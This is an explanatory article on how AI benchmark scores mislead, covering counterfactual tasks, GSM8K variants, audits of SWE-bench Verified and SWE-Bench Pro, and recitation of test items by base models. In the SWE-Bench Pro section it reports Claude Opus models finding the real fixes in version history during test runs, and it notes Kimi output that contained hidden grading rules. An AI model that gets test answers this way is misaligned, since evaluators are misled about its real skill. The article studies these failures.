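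The number of tokens in o1's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI reported, was further evidence. In two of the five pairs of tasks, including the one with first and second letters, o1 used far more tokens on the rare version even though its accuracy was almost the same on both. In the other three pairs, it used about the same number of tokens for each version. Reasoning seems to have let o1 compensate for unfamiliarity by doing more work, at least on easy items.

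McCoy and colleagues suggest that letting a model run Python code might avoid the problem. A few lines of code can decode any shift exactly, whatever the sentence. Testing a model with such a tool would show whether it can complete the task, but would reveal little about whether the model itself still favours likely text.

### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and Google's PaLM-2. They reasoned that a model that has learned a general procedure should do about as well under the new rules.

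The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in other bases. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries at nine instead of ten. In 27 + 35, the right-hand column adds up to twelve, which is one nine with three left over, so the last digit is 3 and 1 is carried. The left-hand column is then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. In base 10, the same digits would give 62.

A model might fail because it ignored the new number base rather than because it cannot add. Wu and colleagues therefore included a comprehension check that asked what number comes next. In base 9, for example, 30 comes after 28. Half of the numbers in the check ended in the base's highest digit and half ended in 0.

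| GPT-4's accuracy | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Addition, told to work step by step | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
| Addition, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88% | 99.9% | 87% | 89% |

GPT-4 mostly understood base 9 but still got most of the sums wrong. The other models' results are harder to interpret. A model that ignored the rule and counted in base 10 would get the numbers ending in 0 right and score 50% on the base 9 check. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 scored 53.5%, so they may not have understood the rule. Their scores of below 3% on base 9 addition are therefore little evidence of whether they could add under a rule they did understand.

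The altered sums may also have been harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that answers in base 9 have more digits on average and that base 11 has an extra digit symbol. They also kept only sums whose answer differs from the base 10 answer, so every base 9 sum involved a carry, while many of the base 10 sums did not. But GPT-4 got all 1,000 of the base 10 sums right when it answered without step-by-step work, so carrying alone was not the obstacle. The pattern across bases also fits familiarity better than difficulty. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are more common, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to 10.

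The last row of the table weakens the conclusion that GPT-4 lacked a general procedure. Wu and colleagues stress that worked examples did not close the gap in bases 9, 11 and 16. Yet accuracy in base 9 rose from 39% to 88% when the prompt included examples that showed the method but not the answers to the new sums. GPT-4 could evidently do most of this arithmetic, but the plain prompt did not elicit it.

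Accuracy also dropped on tasks other than arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a chess opening was legal 88% of the time. When the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, it was right only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though it named the new starting squares perfectly. On logic problems, false premises such as "all corgis are reptiles" lowered its accuracy from 99% to 83%. It also became much worse at predicting what a Python program would print when list positions were counted from 1 instead of 0.

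Models that did better on the usual version of a task generally did better on the altered version too. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, a more moderate position than their title might suggest.

### New school problems of the same difficulty

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Its questions have been public ever since, so a model could have trained on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, from people who had no help from language models. In one, a man has bought 6 shares at $40 each and wants to know what price would earn him $24. (The answer is $44.)

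The comparison works only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, and tested the match on people. Given four old problems and one new one, 19 people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In another test, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. With so few people the difference means little, but there is no sign that the new problems were harder.

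The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems. With about 1,200 questions in each test and scores around 70%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is nearly 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain an 8-point gap. Smaller gaps are more convincing when they recur across related models. Microsoft's Phi models and those from the French company Mistral scored lower on the new problems at almost every size. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. The leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had little or no gap, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

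A model that scored lower on the new problems could still do more than recall memorised answers. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama-2-70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

#### The link to memorisation

Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions, since models usually assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities to the questions tended to have larger gaps. The paper reports 0.36 as the rank correlation in one place and as its square in another. The link is probably modest, because Kendall's τ, another measure of it, was 0.29, which fits a correlation of 0.36 better than one of 0.6 (the square root of 0.36).

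Some individual models did not fit it at all. Llemma, an open mathematics model, found the test questions very probable but had almost no gap. Its developers had published its training data, which contained a few GSM8K examples. Math-Shepherd, a version of a Mistral model, had one of the largest gaps but did not find the questions especially probable. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual steps of reasoning, which may have carried information about GSM8K solutions even if the questions never appeared. Developers can also narrow a model towards a test by collecting similar problems or by keeping whichever version of the model scores best on it. (Other tests look for verbatim recall of GSM8K questions directly.)

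The best models might have had no gap because their developers kept the test questions out of the training data, or because the models could solve such problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have removed the test questions for just one model.

These results date from mid-2024, when the top models already scored above 95% on GSM8K, leaving little room for a gap to show. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so newer models might have trained on its problems too.

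### New names and numbers in old problems

Writing new problems by hand is slow, but a template can generate as many as a tester wants. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled each one in 50 ways. It also introduced GSM-NoOp, a set of versions with an extra clause that should not affect the answer.

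The table shows a shortened GSM8K problem from the paper, with illustrative examples of how it could change.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Sophie's nephew has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. How many balls are in the tube? | 14 |
| New name and numbers | Maya's nephew has 64 blocks, 37 stuffed animals and 52 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 271 toys. How many balls are in the tube? | 118 |
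| Irrelevant clause | The same as the second version, with the added sentence "Six of the blocks are smaller than the rest." | 118 |

A model that wrongly left out the six small blocks would answer 124.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on versions of the problems with new names and numbers. They emphasised that each model's score varied from one set of 100 problems to another, and that most models did worse on average than on the originals. They concluded that language models do not perform formal reasoning.

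#### The statistical objections

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reply that the variation between sets is about what chance would produce. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 74% on the original problems. On 100 questions, that score has a standard error of 4.4 points, so scores from about 65% to 83% would be unsurprising. Its scores on the 50 new sets ran from about 69% to 81%.

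They also tested whether each model's average had changed. Three of the 25 models were significantly worse on the new versions, one was significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. Taking several models together gave weak evidence of a general drop. With only 100 original problems, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the test would often miss a true drop of 5 points. The evidence for most individual models was therefore weak, and their scores may or may not have fallen.

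The new problems may also have been harder. In the toy problem, the template drew the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it could not produce the original values of 62 and 14. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in additions of different lengths, and used these error rates to predict the effect of the ranges. For Phi-3.5-mini, the predicted chance of getting all three calculations right was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller, more realistic ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the predicted difference was only 0.8 points. Both predictions come from a single template, so they show that larger numbers could matter, but not how much they did.

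Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the whole set and found that the numbers in the new problems were larger overall than those in the originals. They then reran 20 of the open models and compared each original with its own 50 variants, using a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others. Eight of the 20 showed a significant change in accuracy, more than Ivanova and colleagues had found with less detailed data. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result among 20 models.

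To account for the larger numbers, Długosz and colleagues gave each problem a score, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. Making a number ten times as large adds 1 to the score. The original toy problem scores 5.1 and the altered one in the table scores 7.5. Half of the remaining cases were no longer significant after controlling for this score. The wording and layout of the worked examples also mattered, since five of the eight models showed no significant effect under any of four alternative prompts.

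A few small models from 2023 and 2024 seem to have had a real weakness with altered problems, partly because of arithmetic. This is a much narrower conclusion than the original one, which was about language models in general.

### Clauses that should not matter

The evidence that irrelevant clauses hurt performance was stronger. Some models lost as much as 65% of their accuracy, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Ivanova and colleagues applied the same tests as before and found that every model did significantly worse.

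In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the problems with added clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. With all of these clauses included, the drop in accuracy was almost the same as in 2024.

But many of the clauses were arguably relevant. In one, three of a basketball player's shots were "confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which affects the number of points. GPT-5.5 checked every clause and judged only 117 of the 945 to be irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, the drop was between 0 and 2 points for all three models, too small to distinguish from zero.

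GPT-4o's result is the most informative of the three because the rerun used the version that was current when the original paper came out. Its drop disappeared even though the model hadn't changed, so progress since 2024 can't explain the difference. If Apple's clauses were as ambiguous as the new ones, much of the original result came from models reasonably treating the extra information as relevant. Nobody outside Apple can check this unless Apple releases the problems.

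The filter may have been too strict, though. It removed the clause "though last season the same bags used to contain 8 kgs each", which a careful reader would ignore, but kept one about a worker's days off in an earlier month. Opus 4.6 also checked the clauses and kept 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, so the two models often disagreed about what was ambiguous. A model used as the filter might also remove the clauses that tend to mislead models. However, the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either model's selection, including Opus 4.6's larger one.

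With 117 problems, a small drop could still go unnoticed, because the margin of error at 95% accuracy is about 4 points. But a drop as large as GPT-4o's original 32 points would have been obvious.

### Memory, habit and difficulty

None of these designs separates all three explanations. The table shows how each one deals with them.

| Change to the problem | Memory of the item | Habit with the type of problem | Difficulty |
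|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cipher or sorting order | Same for both versions | Tested | Similar by design |
| Unfamiliar number base | Unlikely to explain the drop | Tested | Slightly higher |
| New school problems (GSM1k) | Tested | Not tested | Matched, and checked with people |
| New numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | Tested | Not tested | Higher, because the numbers are larger |
| Irrelevant clauses (GSM-NoOp) | Mixed with habit | Tested | Unclear when the clause is ambiguous |

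The news sentences in the cipher tests came from a public website, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training. That exposure could have helped it decode ordinary sentences more often than shuffled ones, but could not explain why it did so much better with a shift of 3 than with a shift of 2, because the sentences were the same for both shifts.

The new problems in GSM1k are of the same type as the old ones, so a model that had learned only a narrow method for school word problems would do equally well on both. The small gaps between the best models' scores on the two sets are therefore good evidence that these models had not memorised the answers, but not evidence that they could handle an unfamiliar rule.

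By 2024, the best models showed little or no gap between familiar and new school mathematics problems, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* treats the benchmark as saturated for current models. The evidence on unfamiliar rules is older. The newest model Wu and colleagues tested was the 2023 version of GPT-4. The newest McCoy and colleagues tested was the o1 preview, which still did much better on likely text than on unlikely text. Their results don't show whether that gap persists in the strongest models of 2026. Repeating the tests would require problems hard enough to produce some errors, because o1 was less accurate on rare tasks than on common ones only in the harder versions.

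## Coding tests that stopped measuring skill: SWE-bench Verified and its successors

A coding task can have many correct solutions, unlike most school mathematics problems, so testers run the model's program and check how it behaves. In principle this is fairer than comparing text. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, in August 2024, and it became the standard benchmark of this kind that year. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to stop too.

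### Turning a repaired bug into a test

The original SWE-bench, published in 2023, draws on the public history of open-source projects. When users find a fault, they describe it in an "issue" on the hosting site GitHub. A programmer then submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, often with new automatic tests to confirm that the change works. Once a project has accepted the change, the makers of the benchmark have all they need for a task:

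1. They restore the code to its state just before the fix.
2. They give the model that code and the text of the issue.
3. The model writes its own change to the code.
4. Software applies the change and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen.

One set of tests fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other set checks that the model's change has broken nothing else. These tests pass both before and after the project's own fix, which researchers call the gold patch. A model gets credit only if every test in both sets passes, but its change does not have to resemble the gold patch.

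SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Its design is weak because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, not to grade other people's. OpenAI found tests that rejected correct fixes, issues too vague to show what the tests required, and tests that failed because of the operating system or Python version.

To build the Verified set, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500. Three developers judged each task independently. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, reported that GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one, and suggested that the original had underestimated what models could do. The score would also have risen if the review had removed the harder tasks.

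Most of the surviving tasks are small. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the reviewers expected an experienced engineer to need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They expected only three to take more than four hours. Even a perfect score would therefore have shown skill at short, well-described repairs but given little evidence about larger projects. The scores still mattered beyond marketing, because OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes software engineering ability as a key part of how the company rated the risk of a model acting autonomously.

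### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

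| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. It audited only tasks that had given o3 trouble, a group that will always include any task with an impossible test. The 16% is a minimum, because nobody re-examined the other 362 tasks, and studying a model's failures is a poor way to find tests that accept bad fixes. It is still well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

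If no model could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the leading score at the time. OpenAI describes those tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so a model might pass some of them and score higher. But most of the points still to be gained were on tasks that did not measure skill.

#### A test that requires a name

One of the over-strict tests belongs to Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. It comes with a program that draws diagrams of the parts of a piece of software. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code saying what kind of value a variable holds. For a variable marked as text, the user wanted the diagram to show something like "a : String". The project's fix included a new helper function called `get_annotation`, and a hidden test file begins by importing it:

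```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue does not mention that name. If a model does the same work in a function called `read_hint`, the import fails and none of the tests in the file can run. The model then fails the task even if every diagram is correct.

#### A test of two other bugs

The `nthroot_mod` function in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, when a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, 0 belongs in the answer because 0⁵ and 289 (17 × 17) both leave no remainder when divided by 17.

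That fault is easy to fix, but the project's programmers addressed three issues in a single pull request, which also made the function work when p is not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues, although the task description covers only one. OpenAI often saw models fix the described issue correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had "maybe added" such a parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2. Django did add it in 4.1, and the information most likely came from Django's release notes in the model's training data.

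To look for recall more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests of each task and had it question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach as it went. A model judge rated how much each reply revealed. In the cases that looked most serious, a second judge checked GPT-5's questions, because they could have given the answer away by accident.

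The published example from Gemini 3 Flash is the most convincing. The model received a task's ID and a request for the text and the fix, with no other clue. It reproduced the change, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in two patterns that Django uses to check usernames. (In Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so a username could end with one.)

GPT-5.2 was given more help, including an ID and part of a description concerning a missing username. It wrote the condition from the real fix, `if username is None or password is None`, including the password check, which the hint did not mention. OpenAI calls the output the exact gold patch, but the model put the lines too early in the function, before the code that looks for a username under another name. It seems to have memorized the condition and guessed where to put it. On a site where people log in with an email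 address, the model's version could reject valid users.

The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is the weakest of the three. The model recited a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy almost perfectly. But those lines were in the library before the fix, which deleted them, so any model trained on Astropy's source code might remember them. Remembering them would give little advantage on the test, because a model working on the task could open the file and the prompt had already described the change.

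OpenAI concludes that all three models had seen some of the tasks or solutions, and gives no count of how many each could recite. (Researchers have developed more systematic methods for detecting leaks.)

#### Why bad tests reward recall

A model that can fix the bug will pass a sound test whether or not it has seen the answer, so memory helps only when the model lacks the skill. An over-strict test can reject a correct fix. The Pylint task, for example, requires the name `get_annotation`, so a model that remembers the name passes, while an equally good programmer who chose another name fails.

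The 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the best score rose over the preceding six months. A lead of a few points near the top of the leaderboard was therefore no longer good evidence of better engineering. Recall did not necessarily cause the rise, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks, and a model can sometimes guess a natural name.

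### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement until better tests were ready. The data company Scale AI maintains the benchmark, which also draws its tasks from the histories of real projects. The tasks are longer, and 731 of them are public. OpenAI had found that models could recall some of this material too, though less often, and no model could produce a complete gold patch word for word.

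The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

This time the screening covered the entire public set. An automatic filter checked each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks separately. In the first, AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code examined the tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true number could be higher.

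OpenAI found the same two faults as in the Verified set, plus two more. Some prompts pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour, and some tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents chose them in only 4.1%. The two reviews differed most on this fault, so the number of weak tests is particularly uncertain.

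The engineers' figures also imply that models passed some tasks whose tests were liable to reject correct fixes. If 34.1% of tasks were broken and the main fault in 9.4% was a lenient test, then a correct fix was liable to fail in the remaining 24.7%. A model that failed all of those and passed everything else would score 75.3%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a fifth of them. Luck may explain some of these passes, because a strict test does not reject every correct fix. The model may also have recalled some of the solutions.

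#### Answers left in the test environment

In May 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that Datacurve, a startup with a competing benchmark, had found models looking up the answers to SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The test environment included each project's complete version history, which contained the real fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the fix in more than 12% of the runs that Datacurve reviewed. Lookups accounted for about a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this.

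Each model had only about 90 reviewed runs, so 12% is about 11 runs and the exact shares are uncertain. A pass obtained this way is not evidence that the model could have written the fix. Such passes are easy to prevent. Before running SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and cuts off network access.

The prompt may also have affected these results. SWE-Bench Pro's prompt template includes an instruction not to modify the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and ran its own tests in 28% of its runs there, and GPT-5.4 did so in 18%. On Datacurve's benchmark, which has no such instruction, both did so in more than 80% of runs. Some agents probably took the instruction as a reason not to write any tests, but the tasks also differ, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

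### How faulty graders distort a score

Datacurve's main finding was that SWE-Bench Pro's tests often misgraded fixes. It drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a model judge decide independently whether each fix worked. According to the judge, the tests accepted wrong fixes in 8.5% of cases and rejected correct ones in 24%. VentureBeat adds that about a third of all verdicts were wrong, which fits these figures only if both are shares of all the runs. In that case, the average score in the sample was about 15 points too low. The judge could have made mistakes, and Datacurve had a reason to find fault with a rival. But OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the tasks by a different method, which makes the finding easier to believe.

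The two kinds of error do not simply cancel out. Let c be the share of a model's fixes that really work, r the share of working fixes that the tests reject, and a the share of faulty fixes that they accept. Then:

measured score = c × (1 − r) + (1 − c) × a

If the tests reject 25% of working fixes (r) and accept 10% of broken ones (a), a strong model whose fixes work 80% of the time will score 62%, and a weak model whose fixes work 10% of the time will score 16.5%. The gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 45.5. Errors like these can make leaderboard scores look close even when the models differ a lot.

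Recall does more damage because it changes r, the share of working fixes that the tests reject, for some models and not for others. A third model whose fixes work 70% of the time should score 55.5%. If it has memorized the names and extra features that the tests require, so that the tests reject only 5% of its working fixes, it will score 69.5% and beat the stronger model, which was not trained on the answers.

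### Repairing Terminal-Bench

If the defects are about equally bad for every model, repairing them should raise the scores without changing the models' ranking. Buchanan, Linderman and Re report a case of this in *Benchmarks as Software*. They used automatic checks and a model judge to audit Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark whose tasks an agent carries out by typing commands. They found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks (31%) and released a repaired version, 2.1.

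The repairs raised the scores of 19 agents by as much as 12 points. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.958, which corresponds to a typical move of between one and two places. A move that small could change a buyer's choice between two neighbouring agents, but not between one at the top of the table and one at the bottom.

The software around the model mattered more than the defects did. An agent runs inside a harness, the program that passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. When Buchanan and colleagues moved an OpenAI model from the company's Codex harness to Terminus 2, its accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap, so the drop came from the time limit rather than a lack of ability. Scores on SWE-bench Verified also improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness and raised its limits in February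 2026.

Computing resources can also affect scores. Anthropic found that 5.8% of coding-agent runs failed from infrastructure errors under strict resource limits, compared with 0.5% with no limits. Tripling the allowance prevented many crashes but did not significantly raise the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Extra resources helped agents solve more tasks only beyond that point.

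In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no leaderboard should be trusted without an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A second score would have been very useful for SWE-bench Verified, but its meaning depends on how the audit selects tasks. OpenAI looked for flaws only among tasks that o3 had trouble with, so dropping the 82 flawed tasks would remove many tests that are too strict but leave any that are too lenient.

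### Writing the tasks from scratch

After the second audit, OpenAI advised having experienced developers write tasks for the purpose instead of relying on old pull requests. Datacurve had already done this with DeepSWE, released in May 2026. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the benchmark has 113 tasks across 91 open-source projects in five languages: TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. The tasks are new and their solutions were never added to the projects, so the solutions were not in public code for models to train on. Epoch AI explains that each task has a hand-written grader that checks what the program does, regardless of how the code is written.

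The tasks are also larger. The average solution adds 668 lines of code, compared with 120 in SWE-Bench Pro, and the instructions are less than half as long. At launch GPT-5.5 solved 70%, GPT-5.4 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none, although it had scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat suggests that mid-tier models had been doing too well on easier and possibly contaminated tests. Contamination may have helped Haiku, but a small model could also fail every task because the average solution needs more than five times as much code.

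Datacurve reports that DeepSWE's graders wrongly accepted 0.3% of fixes and wrongly rejected 1.1%, in the same check that found so many errors in SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve makes DeepSWE and stands to benefit if it replaces a competitor's benchmark. DeepSWE leaves out C++ and Java, and it requires every model to edit files through general commands instead of the editing tools it was trained to use. Still, *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices.

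Other replacements define a good solution more carefully. *SWE-Bench ProMax*, a set of large code reorganisations, removed tests that a manual review found too narrow or too broad. The best model tested solved 41.2%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses criteria from open-source maintainers, who judge whether they would accept a change into their code. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and any other solution receives a weighted total. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, argues that agentic software engineering is "far from solved".

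| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

These five models scored within 8 points of each other on the older version, but their scores span 21 points on the newer one. Bigger tasks and stricter criteria can both widen the spread, and the scores alone do not show which had the larger effect.

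### Altering DeepSWE: MaxxBench

Datacurve published all of DeepSWE's tasks, together with complete records of the agents' attempts. Outsiders need this material to check the benchmark, but developers can also train on it. A model released in the autumn may therefore have been trained on tasks that were new in May 2026.

In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench to test whether agents could handle changes to familiar coding tasks. They altered the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updated the solutions and tests to match. One change required lowercase filenames. A model that had memorized the original solution might use the old names and fail.

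In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two Chinese models. They used the same harness for both versions of each task, running the original four times and the altered version twice.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

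The left-hand column also shows how quickly DeepSWE scores are rising toward the maximum. Both models scored above 70%, which was the top score on the full benchmark at its launch, although the comparison is rough because these results used a different harness and only a subset of the tasks.

The drops are unlikely to be due to chance. If each version had a separate set of 89 tasks and each task were run once, the margin of error on the difference would be 12 to 13 points. Matching the tasks and repeating the runs should narrow that margin, but the size of each drop is still quite uncertain.

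Qin and colleagues take the results as a sign that models may be overfitted to particular benchmarks, but the altered tasks may just be harder, as the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic were. Suppose each change adds one requirement, and a model that would have solved the original meets the new requirement 82% of the time. DeepSeek's expected score is then 75.8% × 0.82, or 62%, and Kimi's is 83.8% × 0.82, or 69%. Both are within about a point of the real results. An added requirement that is equally hard for both models would therefore produce drops of about this size without any memorisation. Faults in the rewritten tests could also lower the scores.

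A fairer comparison would include a model whose training ended before Datacurve released DeepSWE. If that model lost about the same share of its score, greater difficulty would be the likely cause. A much smaller loss would suggest that the newer models had learned the original tasks. Researchers could also check the failed attempts for cases where the models followed the old requirement instead of the new one. Such mistakes would be much better evidence of memorization than a lower score. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output has included hidden grading rules that were not in its instructions.

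## Finding memorised test questions inside a model

OpenAI found memorised bug fixes by questioning chat models, but some of its questions contained clues. Base models allow a cleaner test because they sometimes write out test questions when the prompt contains no part of them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the November 2026 paper that repeated the MaxxBench comparison, ran this test on four open base models from Chinese companies: Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Tencent's Hy3-preview and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. Baidu's model wrote out nearly all of one coding test, along with the official solutions.

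### Letting a model write past its answer

If a prompt contains several questions with answers and then one more question, a base model will answer it and carry on with another question in the same layout. Testers normally cut the output off after the answer. Qin and colleagues let it continue. A model that has not memorised the test should make up a new question, but one that has may write the next real one. The procedure is:

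1. Give the model three to eight solved examples and one question from the test.
2. Turn off the settings that normally end the output, so that the model writes until it reaches a length limit.
3. Compare everything after the answer with the rest of the test, leaving out the question and examples in the prompt.
4. Count a test item as leaked only if the whole question, all its options or its accompanying passage, and the reference answer appear together.
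5. Do this for every question, then divide the number of different leaked items by the size of the test.

The comparison ignores capital letters and spacing, but a paraphrase doesn't count as a match. On coding tests, the model has to reproduce the official solution, so a different program doesn't count even if it works.

In one run, the prompt ended with problem 66 of the coding test HumanEval. ERNIE solved it and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, each with its official solution. Its version of problem 67 had the original's typo, "examble". After answering one question from OpenBookQA, the school science test, ERNIE wrote 15 more, and 14 matched real test items completely.

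A model trained only on single questions scattered across web pages could not learn which question comes next in a test. ERNIE's training data therefore probably included the test files themselves, or copies that kept their order. Baidu may have collected them by accident, since the tests are public.

### What the four models reproduced

The study covered 20 benchmarks. The table shows the share of items that leaked on six of them.

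| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

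On the WinoGrande benchmark, all four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of the items, including the two models with few matches on other benchmarks. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model given one sentence in the prompt can write the other even if that sentence was not in its training data, so Qin and colleagues do not treat these matches as evidence of a leak.

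A result of 0% does not prove that a model wasn't trained on the test. A model can learn the answers without being able to recite the questions word for word, and a prompt may fail to trigger the recitation. The length limit was 256 tokens on MMLU, enough for a question or two, and 4,096 on GPQA, so the rates for different benchmarks are not directly comparable. The method also needs a base model that testers can run with stopping turned off, which rules out most commercial systems.

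### The Anti-Hack score

To estimate how much of a score depends on leaked items, Qin and colleagues mark all of them wrong and leave the size of the test unchanged:

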